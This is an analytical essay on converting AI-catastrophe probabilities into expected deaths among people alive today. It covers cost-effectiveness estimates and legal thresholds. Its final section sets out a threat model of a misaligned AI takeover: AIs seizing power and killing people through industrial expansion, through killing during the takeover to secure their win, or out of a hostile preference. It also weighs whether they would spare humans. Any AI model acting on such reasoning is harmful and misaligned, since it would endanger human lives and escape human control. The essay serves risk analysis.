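# Death tolls of AI catastrophes short of extinction, counted in present lives

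## Turning a risk of catastrophe into a number of deaths

An AI catastrophe is a disaster that artificial intelligence causes or makes much worse. For example, a terrorist group might build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, or two great powers might go to war over who controls the technology. Misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, might take power away from humans altogether. Many of the best-known arguments for spending money to prevent such events appeal to future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. But Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should do much more about catastrophic risk "even if future generations do not matter at all", because a catastrophe could kill billions of people. Making this kind of argument requires an estimate of how many people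 a catastrophe would kill.

A common shortcut multiplies the probability of an AI catastrophe by the world's population. With an invented probability of 10% and a population of 8 billion, the result is 800 million expected deaths. That figure is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and not a prediction that 800 million people will die. The shortcut assumes that either all 8 billion people die or none do.

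The shortcut is correct only if every catastrophe inside that 10% kills everyone, soon and at roughly the same time. If some people survive, the figure is too high. It is also too high if the catastrophe comes in 2070, because most people who are now 60 will have died of something else by then. A slow catastrophe can make it too high as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the loss of humanity's ability to reproduce from extinction itself. If people could no longer have children, humanity would die out, but everyone alive at the start might die of old age.

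### The general formula

The repair is to list the outcomes separately and give each its own death toll:

$$D=\sum_i p_i \, f_i \, N_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, $N_i$ is the number of people alive when it happens, and $f_i$ is the death fraction, the expected share of those people who die. The outcomes must not overlap, or the sum counts some deaths twice. When only today's people count, the formula needs one more factor, the cohort share $s_i$, which is the share of people alive today who would still be alive at the date of outcome $i$. The population is then today's, $N_0$:

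$$D_{\text{today}}=N_0\sum_i p_i \, f_i \, s_i$$

Set every $f_i$ and every $s_i$ to 1 and this collapses into the shortcut, total probability times 8 billion.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the 10% splits into a 2% chance of extinction and an 8% chance of a disaster that kills one person in ten. With the population still at 8 billion, extinction contributes 0.02 × 1 × 8 billion, or 160 million expected deaths, and the lesser disaster contributes 0.08 × 0.1 × 8 billion, or 64 million. The total is 224 million, a little over a quarter of what the shortcut gave, although the probability of "an AI catastrophe" is still 10%. If extinction comes early, when 90% of today's people are still alive, and the other disaster comes later, when 70% are, the total for today's people falls to about 189 million.

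The second formula implicitly assumes that the catastrophe kills the same fraction of today's people as of everyone else alive at the time, though today's people will by then be older than average. Shulman and Thornley explicitly make a similar assumption, that everyone runs an equal risk of dying in the catastrophe. This is trivially true for an extinction, but it may well be false for a famine or a pandemic, which could kill a much larger share of the old than of the young.

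### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

Published probabilities of catastrophe rarely include the fraction of people who would die. Instead, they come with a word for the outcome, and three of the words in use are easy to confuse.

*Extinction* is the death of every human, or of so many that the species ends. An *existential catastrophe*, as the philosopher Toby Ord defines it, destroys humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also events with survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki list two such events, an irreversible collapse of civilization and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, the second of which could happen while people stay alive and even prosperous. An existential catastrophe can therefore kill anywhere from no one to everyone. A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity, whether or not the survivors recover. Each author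 who uses the term has to specify how large a share, and Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths.

The probability of a catastrophe can be much higher than the probability of an existential one, as with nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 0.1%, and the risk of a full-scale nuclear war over the same period at about 5%, which is fifty times higher. The gap exists because Ord doesn't count a war as existential if humanity recovers from it, even if recovery takes several thousand years. Treating the 0.1% as the whole risk and multiplying it by 8 billion people gives 8 million expected deaths. Using the 5%, with the toll of at least 5 billion that Shulman and Thornley assume for a full-scale war, gives at least 250 million.

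For AI, the error can instead be to count too many deaths. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI causes human extinction *or* humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey answer alone doesn't show how that 5% divides between the two. It would mean 400 million expected deaths if all of it were sudden extinction in the near future, but very few if nearly all of it were disempowerment without killing.

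Even when a question is purely about deaths, the estimated probability depends heavily on the cut-off. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 10% for an engineered pandemic that kills at least 1 billion people before 2100, and 2% for one that causes extinction.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Lawmakers and AI companies use the same vocabulary for much smaller events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a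 biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis.

New York's threshold changed in the same way. The original RAISE Act applied to "critical harm", which meant 100 or more people dead or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators have since replaced "critical harm" with California's term, and the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same threshold of "more than fifty people". These thresholds determine when a developer has to plan, report and disclose, and are not estimates of how many people an AI disaster would kill.

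OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its policy for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and European Union law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, and OpenAI notes there that the older policy may define catastrophic risk differently. The higher threshold may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, the company was still applying the existing version to a new model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

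Forecasters and researchers use thresholds several orders of magnitude higher. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a question on whether the human population will fall by at least 10% within five years or less, or about 800 million people at today's population. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also set the threshold for a "catastrophic" risk at roughly 10% of the world's population, but they count people *affected*. Their examples include mass unemployment and surveillance of hundreds of millions of people, which need not cause any deaths.

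| Term | Used by | Smallest event that qualifies | Possible with no deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes |
| Systemic risk | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses | Yes |
| Severe harm | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes |
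| Catastrophic risk | Grey and Segerie | About 10% of the world's people affected | Yes |
| Population drop | Metaculus | A 10% fall within five years | No |
| Global catastrophe | Shulman and Thornley | 5 billion deaths | No |
| Existential catastrophe | Ord | Permanent loss of humanity's potential | Yes |

Definitions of an AI catastrophe have thresholds ranging from 50 deaths to 5 billion, a factor of 100 million, so a "probability of an AI catastrophe" alone gives almost no information about deaths. Stating the threshold doesn't determine the death fraction either, because a threshold is only a minimum. Under the 5-billion definition, the death fraction in a world of 8 billion could be anywhere from 62.5% to 100%. Under the legal definitions, the minimum number of deaths is zero, because a cyberattack that destroys enough property qualifies even if it hurts no one.

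### Life-years and the value of a statistical life

A count of deaths treats the death of an 85-year-old and the death of a child as equal losses. *Life-years lost* are the years that the victims would otherwise have lived. For example, a million deaths would mean 8 million life-years lost if each victim had 8 years left, and 60 million if each had 60. Shulman and Thornley use a figure of about 14.6 billion remaining life-years for the US population in 2033, a little over forty per person.

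The choice between counting deaths and counting life-years lost matters more the later the catastrophe comes. By 2060 fewer of today's people will be alive, and those who are will have fewer years left. Both changes reduce the life-years lost, but only the first reduces the number of deaths, so if only today's people are counted, life-years lost fall faster with delay than deaths do.

Governments that want to compare lives with money use the *value of a statistical life*. Economists find out what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, either by asking them or by looking at how much they spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or how much extra pay they get for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, which Shulman and Thornley use, was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. At that figure, an average person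 would pay about $1,180 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people do so, they pay $11.8 million in total and can expect one fewer death among them.

Because of that derivation, the figure fits a policy that makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, which gives everyone a small cut in risk. Multiplying it by a whole death toll makes no sense. At $11.8 million each, 8 billion deaths come to about $94 quadrillion, which is hundreds of times what the world economy produces in a year and more than anyone could pay.

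Some health economists put a price on years of life instead of whole lives. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, one of the values Shulman and Thornley try, the life of an average American with about forty years left is worth roughly $4 million, about a third of the Department of Transportation's figure. The choice of method can therefore change the value of the same deaths threefold, even among people who agree about the risk from AI.

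Cost-benefit analysts also discount the future. US agencies apply rates between 2% and 7% a year, and at 7% a death prevented ten years from now counts for about half as much as one prevented today. Discounting gives less weight to every later death, even that of someone certain to be alive until then, whereas the cohort share removes people who will already have died. Because the two adjustments are different, a calculation can properly include both.

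### Parfit's comparison

The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills 100%. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the war that kills 99%, or between the two wars.

Counted in lives present at the time, the answer is plain arithmetic. With 8 billion people, the step from peace to the 99% war costs 7.92 billion lives, and the step from there to extinction costs another 80 million. The earlier step is 99 times as large. Parfit thought most people would give this answer, and that it was badly wrong. The surviving 1% could rebuild, and their descendants might live for a very long time; extinction rules all of those people out, so on Parfit's view the last step is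 by far the worse. (The reasoning needs the survivors to recover. If the population stayed forever at 1% of what it would have been, the 99% war would cost the future 99% of its people as well, and the ratio of 99 to 1 would come back.)

For someone who counts only present lives, the harm is proportional to the number of deaths, so a 10% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is exactly as bad as a 1% chance of losing all of it. The death toll of a disaster with survivors therefore matters much more to them than to someone who accepts Parfit's answer and considers extinction far worse than any such disaster. In the invented example above, the disaster with survivors accounted for 64 million of the 224 million expected deaths. If it killed half of humanity instead of a tenth, it would account for 320 million, and the total would more than double to 480 million, with every probability unchanged.

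## Published calculations and the death tolls they assume

Since 2018 several writers have estimated the value of preventing a catastrophe if only present lives count. Their estimates differ by orders of magnitude, mainly because they make different guesses about how much risk a given sum of money removes. Each writer also has to assume how many people a catastrophe would kill, and usually does so in a single line with little argument.

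### Dollars per life

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, wanted to answer people who think that preventing extinction is worthwhile only if it is good to bring new people into existence. The calculation therefore leaves new people out. It starts with the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, whose mean age was 38. World life expectancy was 70.5 years, which leaves each of them 32.5 more, or 247 billion life-years lost in total if everybody died tomorrow. (The subtraction is crude, as Lewis admits. Someone who has already reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5, because that average includes people who died young.)

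The next input is a 1% risk of extinction over the century, from all causes together, spread evenly so that each year carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. Spending $1 billion in a given year then lowers that year's risk by a hundredth of its size, an assumption that Lewis borrows from work on biological risks by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. With these numbers, $1 billion saves

$$0.0001\times 0.01\times 247\text{ billion}=247{,}000\text{ life-years},$$

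or one life-year for about $4,000. Lewis's published mean is higher, at $9,200, within a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The likely reason is that the model runs on ranges of values instead of single numbers, and the cases in which the money achieves very little pull the average cost up. At 32.5 years per person, $9,200 per life-year comes to about $300,000 per life. Lewis considered this a good buy by the standards of health care in rich countries, though probably not the best one available.

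The calculation gets its death toll by assuming that "everyone died tomorrow". This causes no error here, because the 1% is a probability of extinction and a sudden extinction kills everyone by definition, so the probability and the toll refer to the same event. The 1% is open to doubt, and so is the idea that $1 billion removes a hundredth of that risk, but the toll of 7.6 billion follows from the definition of extinction.

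In the discussion under Lewis's post, a commenter recalled an earlier estimate for AI alone. It assumed that AI has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone within fifty years, and that an extra $1 billion of safety research would cut this risk by 1% of its size. The research would then save 0.1 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or 8 million, lives in expectation, at $125 each. The cost per life is far lower than Lewis's, but the assumed toll of 8 billion again fits the event, because the commenter specified an AI that kills everyone.

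A comparison of charitable causes that circulated in 2022 among effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money) contains almost the same sum:

$$\frac{\$100\text{ million}\times 30}{8\text{ billion}\times 0.01\times 0.1}=\$375\text{ per life}$$

The $100 million is extra spending on AI safety per year, and the 0.01 is the share of the risk that this spending removes. Both figures come from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The thirty years was the writer's guess. The writer also guessed that 1% meant a hundredth of the risk rather than a whole percentage point. Reading it as a percentage point would have lowered the cost to $37.50. The final 0.1 is Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next century.

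The denominator is the same 8 million expected lives as in the $125 estimate, but the event is different. Shulman and Thornley explain that Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe if it arrives. Multiplying that 10% by 8 billion treats every such catastrophe as an extinction, including any that kill nobody.

The confusion is common enough that the philosopher William MacAskill complained about it when replying to someone who had equated 20 percentage points of existential risk with an 80% chance of survival.

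The 2022 comparison accounts for survivors in its nuclear war calculation but not in its AI calculation. For nuclear war, it multiplies a 40% chance of war by an average of 5 billion deaths, not 8 billion, and arrives at $1,250 per life.

The comparison also lists existential risks in general, at $125 to $1,250 per life, and makes the same mistake in a different form. The figure comes from a proposal to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of existential risk removed, which doesn't show that anyone can remove risk at that price. Some of the projects behind the proposal were also refuges, which would help a few survivors rebuild civilization. A good refuge could lower existential risk considerably while saving almost nobody alive today, so dividing its cost by 8 billion lives makes no sense even if the catastrophe kills nearly everyone. The writer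 later conceded in a note that the figure probably needs a moderate penalty for this reason.

### What a lower risk of death is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, approaches the problem from the other end and asks how much people should be willing to pay. The starting point is Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in economic activity to avoid a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

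$$0.01\times \$10\text{ million}=\$100{,}000$$

to an average American. This is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the $10 million covers the whole of someone's remaining life, whereas GDP is an annual figure. If the danger comes once, in the next ten to twenty years, the $100,000 works out at something like 5% to 10% of income each year, before any allowance for how well the spending works.

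To make that allowance, Jones builds a model in which society picks the share of GDP, $s$, to spend on reducing the risk. At the best choice,

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times v$$

where $\delta$ is the risk of extinction, $v$ is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious values are 0.01 for $\eta$, 1% for $\delta$ and 180 for $v$, and they justify spending about 1.8% of GDP. The full model is less cautious. It assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that a year's entire GDP would remove half of that half. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Across 10 million runs with randomly chosen inputs the average is 8.1%, although in a third of the runs the best level is zero.

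Jones converts existential risk from AI into deaths by treating it "just like we modeled mortality in the Covid-19 pandemic". The paper then uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably for $\delta$, and counts each percentage point of $\delta$ as a percentage point of each person's risk of dying. This is correct for extinction, but if $\delta$ stands for existential risk in Ord's sense, the value of $10 million per life should be applied to $\delta$ multiplied by the death fraction.

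This would change the answer more than proportionally. In Jones's own variations, halving the risk from 1% to 0.5% lowers the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3%, and at 0.1% it is zero. Solving the model's equation with the other baseline values unchanged shows that the best level falls to zero at a risk of death of about 0.24%. So if 1% were the probability of an existential catastrophe, and fewer than about a quarter of people died in one, a selfish society should spend nothing.

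In Jones's defence, 1% is lower than the estimates in a survey Jones cites, in which more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median existential risk of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. If the risk is 10% and such a catastrophe would kill only one person in ten, each person's risk of death is 1%, the same risk the $100,000 figure is based on. The simple version of the argument therefore holds up fairly well even if most people would survive, as long as the survey's 10% is multiplied by the fraction of people killed before it replaces the 1%.

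Shulman and Thornley are more explicit about deaths than anyone else in this section, because they define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They take three of Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one global catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or 17%. Spread evenly over the century, this is 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5/9 of a world population of fewer than 9 billion, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

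Given the definition, the 5/9 is sound. The weak step is the earlier one, which treats Ord's percentages as probabilities of 5 billion deaths. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley largely avoid the problem by using Ord's estimate for a full-scale war. For pandemics they use the existential figure, but point out that it should be higher, since a pandemic could kill 5 billion people without ending humanity's prospects. For AI they use the existential figure uncorrected, though it should be raised to include disasters that kill billions and from which humanity recovers, and lowered to exclude takeovers in which most people survive.

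Less depends on this than one might expect, because the paper's main cost-benefit result doesn't use the 17%. It starts from a separate judgement, that a package of measures costing less than $400 billion would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that differ only in the things we are uncertain about, and they claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. The rest is arithmetic:

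- Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points.
- Over 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

Most of these inputs make the conclusion harder to reach. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

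Ord's figures serve only to check whether a reduction of 0.1 points is plausible. The total risk is 1.85% per decade, so the reduction would remove about a twentieth of it. If, to take an extreme case, none of Ord's AI catastrophes would kill 5 billion people, the total would fall to about 0.8% per decade, and the same reduction would remove an eighth of it, which is harder but not absurd. Of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $299 billion is for defences against pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Their argument could therefore succeed even if AI never killed anyone, but for the same reason it offers only limited support for spending on AI in particular.

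### The inflation factor

The size of the error is easy to derive. Suppose that some project lowers the probability of a catastrophe by $\Delta p$ in a world of $N$ people, and that the catastrophe would kill a fraction $f$ of them. The project saves $\Delta p \times f \times N$ lives in expectation. A calculation that assumes everyone dies reports $\Delta p \times N$ instead, and the ratio of the two is

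$$\frac{\Delta p\,N}{\Delta p\,f\,N}=\frac{1}{f}$$

The reported number of lives saved is too high by a factor of one divided by the fraction of people who die, and the reported cost per life is too low by the same factor. If half of humanity dies, which is Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for an AI takeover, the factor is 2. If a tenth dies, it is 10. The factor is nearly the same whether a catastrophe kills 90% of people or everyone (1.1 against 1), but it is five times as large if 2% die as if 10% do (50 against 10).

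When a single probability covers several outcomes, $f$ is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose half of all existential catastrophes from AI kill everyone, a quarter kill half of humanity and a quarter kill nobody. The average death fraction is then 0.5 + 0.125 + 0, or 0.625, and the factor is 1.6. The average should cover only the catastrophes that the project actually prevents, and it could differ a lot from the average over all of them. The factor is 1 if the project prevents only the extinctions. A project that prevents only takeovers that kill nobody may do good in other ways, but it saves no lives, so no finite factor can correct a positive estimate of the lives it saves.

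If a calculation already assumes some survivors, the factor by which it is wrong becomes the assumed death fraction divided by the true one. If half of Ord's AI catastrophes killed everyone and the other half killed nobody, the true fraction would be 0.5. Shulman and Thornley's assumed 5/9 would then be only 11% too high, while the $375 figure, which assumes a fraction of 1, would be wrong by a factor of 2.

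| Calculation | Event whose probability it uses | Death fraction it assumes | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, $9,200 per life-year | Extinction from any cause | 1 | 1 |
| The 2022 comparison, $375 per life | Ord's existential catastrophe from AI | 1 | 1/f |
| Jones, $100,000 per person | A 1% risk of death for each person | 1, if the 1% is a risk of extinction | 1, or 1/f if the 1% is a risk of existential catastrophe |
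| Shulman and Thornley, $646 billion | A catastrophe with at least 5 billion deaths | 5/9 | At most 1 |

The factor in the last row is at most 1 because 5/9 is a minimum. If every global catastrophe killed everyone, the true benefit would be 1.8 times the reported benefit.

### What counting only extinction leaves out

Lewis's calculation understates the lives saved because it counts only extinction, and money that makes extinction less likely will usually make smaller disasters less likely too. A commenter on Lewis's post argued that efforts to stop an engineered pathogen from wiping out humanity would also prevent attacks that kill more than 100 million people, and that these are so much more likely that including them might raise the value of the work tenfold. Another commenter complained that a published model of biological risk had nothing between a disaster with 100,000 deaths and extinction.

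How much this matters depends on how likely the smaller disasters are compared with extinction. If extinction has probability $p_e$, and a smaller disaster has probability $p_s$ and kills a fraction $f_s$ of people, a project that cuts both risks by the same proportion saves

$$1+\frac{p_s\,f_s}{p_e}$$

times as many lives as a count of extinction alone would give. For this to reach 10 with Lewis's 1% risk of extinction, $p_s f_s$ would have to be 9%. If each smaller disaster killed a billion people, that would take a probability of about 68% per century, which is hard to believe. But if the risk of extinction were only 0.01% (an invented figure), a probability of 0.68% would be enough. The tenfold claim could well hold for pathogens, if an attack that kills a billion people is much easier to carry out than one that kills everyone.

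The 2008 conference's median estimates for engineered pandemics were a 10% chance of at least a billion deaths and a 2% chance of extinction. Treated as a single forecast, they imply an 8% chance of a pandemic that kills at least a billion people but not everyone. With 8 billion people alive, this adds at least 80 million expected deaths to the 160 million from extinction, making the total at least one and a half times the extinction-only figure.

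Shulman and Thornley count only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, and they acknowledge that this understates their case. They think the pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if their only benefit were a lower chance of another Covid-19. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the measures to cost.

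A calculation can easily contain both errors, as the $375 figure does. It counts takeovers that leave survivors as if they killed 8 billion people, and it leaves out AI disasters that kill many people but from which humanity recovers, because Ord's 10% excludes them. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Universal death in Bostrom's model

In the calculations above, a higher death toll strengthens the case for spending money on safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a death toll in an argument for accepting risk. The question is whether people alive today would live longer, on average, if someone launched a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) immediately or if nobody ever did. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk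 of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The launch also carries a probability $x$ of "immediate universal death". It raises average life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,$$

that is, if $x$ is below about 97%.

The argument assumes "universal death" if a launch fails, but it doesn't need a death toll that high. If some people would survive a failed launch, launching looks better. Bostrom makes this point near the end of the paper. The model's "P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes human extinction. The highest tolerable probability of a *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher than the highest tolerable P(doom), "plausibly as high as 100%", because it is far from certain that such a system would kill everyone. Footnote 21 adds that in cases that are not all-or-nothing, P(doom) could be the expected fraction of humanity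 that dies at the launch.

The 100% figure assumes that the survivors also get the 1,400 years, even though the superintelligence running the world is misaligned. If they instead live an ordinary 40 years, and a misaligned superintelligence kills half of humanity, the launch raises average life expectancy only if the probability of misalignment is below 98.6%, compared with 97.1% if it kills everyone. With ordinary lifespans for the survivors, the death fraction barely affects the result, because nearly all of the value in the model comes from the extra 1,360 years, and halving the number of deaths does little to make up for losing them.

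A reader objected sharply to the footnote. If P(doom) can be an expected fraction, then the model treats a 97% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain in exchange for 1,400 years of life for the other 3%. Both give an average of 42 years, so the model ranks both above never launching. Yet most people would find the killing monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the killing leaves 240 million people who can have descendants. So, the reader argued, anyone who isn't purely selfish should reject the gamble unless they would also accept the killing. The objection doesn't depend on who gets to live, since a lottery could pick the survivors, either individually or as whole families and groups of friends.

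Bostrom replied that the model shows only that a launch increases life expectancy at risks up to 97%, under its stated assumptions, and not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how years of life are distributed between people, and the possibility that a person's thousandth extra year is worth less to them than their tenth. Later models in the paper include some of these factors, but they are still too schematic to settle what anyone should do. Bostrom also suggested that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the consequences were identical. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance but produces extremely unequal results, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes.

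The first part of this reply is fair to the paper, which Bostrom ends by stating that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the reader answered that the later models have the same problem, with a different percentage in place of 97%. In the simplest model that allows for waiting, if the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to wait just under nine years and launch when the risk is 32%. Average life expectancy is then 774 years. If the 32% is treated as the expected fraction of people killed, it amounts to about 2.5 billion deaths.

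The gamble and the killing are still equivalent after allowing for the declining value of extra years. If a lottery picks the victims, each person faces a 97% chance of death and a 3% chance of a very long life in both cases, so anyone who dislikes risking their own life in one case must dislike it equally in the other. Bostrom's remaining reasons, the difference between killing and allowing progress and the inequality of the results, do distinguish the two cases, but neither is part of a count of expected life-years. The same is true of the reader's concern for future generations. The equivalence holds in any model where harm is proportional to expected deaths, not only in Bostrom's.

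## An AI takeover that leaves survivors

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that an AI takeover would kill about 50% of living people in expectation. This estimate, which gave the inflation factor of 2 above, comes from Redwood's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt also guesses that a takeover has about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and the topic is very speculative, but they are useful because they divide the death toll by cause and put a number on each.

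A takeover here means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power, except through deals with humans that they then largely keep. The 50% is the fraction of people who die in a takeover, so the probability of a takeover has to be estimated separately.

### Three causes of death

The largest cause in Greenblatt's estimate is industrial expansion. AIs that control the planet may want to build on an enormous scale, and in doing so they could boil the oceans with waste heat or strip the biosphere for energy and materials. Everybody would then die unless the AIs made some effort to keep people alive. Greenblatt estimates the chance that they would make enough of an effort as follows:

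- There is an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive.
- If they do, there is a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. That leaves 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%, in which people survive the expansion.
- There is a 30% chance that the motive is a large one, which would usually be enough. This lowers the 20% to about 15%, and 0.85 × 0.85 is about 72%.
- Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all, which raises the chance of survival a little more.

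That leaves a chance of about 25% that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The expected death toll from expansion is about 30% of humanity. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, other disasters that kill a large fraction contribute about 7, and smaller disasters contribute about another 7.

People may also die in the takeover itself. A weak AI has more reason to kill than a strong one, because it has fewer other ways to ensure it wins. An AI with only partial control might exterminate most people to protect what it has. Failed attempts along the way add to the toll, and the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely one of them would gain from something like a pandemic. But an AI may need human allies for a while, and mass killing would lose them. Greenblatt was also moderately persuaded by the history of human coups, which typically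 kill only a small part of a country's population. A reader objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that in countries whose wealth is mostly mineral, the leaders need very few citizens either. Greenblatt guesses that, if expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover kills 25% of people in expectation and has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

The least likely cause is an active wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing. AIs learn from data in which humans are prominent, so one could end up with strange preferences about humans in particular. Somebody might also threaten to harm humanity to extract something from a third party that cares about us. Greenblatt thinks all of this is unlikely, and gives it an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

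Adding up the three causes gives roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of takeovers, Greenblatt thinks about 35% of people die, so the total is

$$0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx0.51$$

which Greenblatt rounds to 50%.

The notes don't show how the 35% was derived, but the figures for the separate causes roughly reproduce it. Outside extinction, expansion accounts for about 14 percentage points of deaths. Dividing that by the 85% of cases in which expansion doesn't kill everyone gives 16%. The takeover itself accounts for 20 points, which divided by 95% of cases gives 21%. If the wish to kill adds 3% and the three causes are independent, the share of people who die is 1 − (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97), or about 36%. The same method gives a 22% chance of extinction, slightly below Greenblatt's 25%. The numbers are therefore consistent with each other, although each one is a guess.

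On these numbers, a takeover would cause about 4 billion expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive. About 2 billion of those come from the possibility of extinction, and the rest from the possibility of a takeover that leaves survivors.

### The cost of sparing people

Greenblatt's optimism about industrial expansion depends on an argument that the AIs would give up almost nothing by keeping people alive. AIs that spread through space could eventually reach an enormous number of galaxies, and the food and energy that humans use are negligible by comparison. The main loss would come from delay, because the universe is expanding and galaxies at the edge of the AIs' reach are always passing permanently out of range.

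But the AIs could expand at full speed until they were able to build shelters, pause while they moved everyone inside, and then carry on. Greenblatt thinks this would probably slow them by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. They would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could ultimately reach. Preserving the Earth as well would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of brains running on computers, might take a trillionth.

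Keeping people alive would take so few resources that a very slight motive could be enough. The AI might care a little about people because of its training. Or someone else, such as aliens it meets later, might offer it something in return for keeping them alive. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants, because each can predict how the other reasons. In reply to a reader's question, Greenblatt guessed that 60% of the motive comes from trade and 40% from the AI's own preferences.

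A slight motive might not be enough, for several reasons. The AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it values. (Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, and more likely to accept a deal from humans.) Several AIs might be racing to expand, in which case any one that stopped to build shelters would lose a substantial share of the available resources to its rivals. Or the AI might never get round to acting on the motive. People and organisations often fail to act on tiny priorities, even ones that take little effort, and an AI might too.

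A slight motive to spare people also does little to prevent deaths from the other two causes. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for humanity may still kill billions of people if doing so makes it noticeably more likely to win.

One reader thought the opposite of Greenblatt, that a slight motive to spare humans would normally fail. A billionth of the reachable universe may be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. An AI could prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, and still prefer the galaxy to the humans. The reader compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples.

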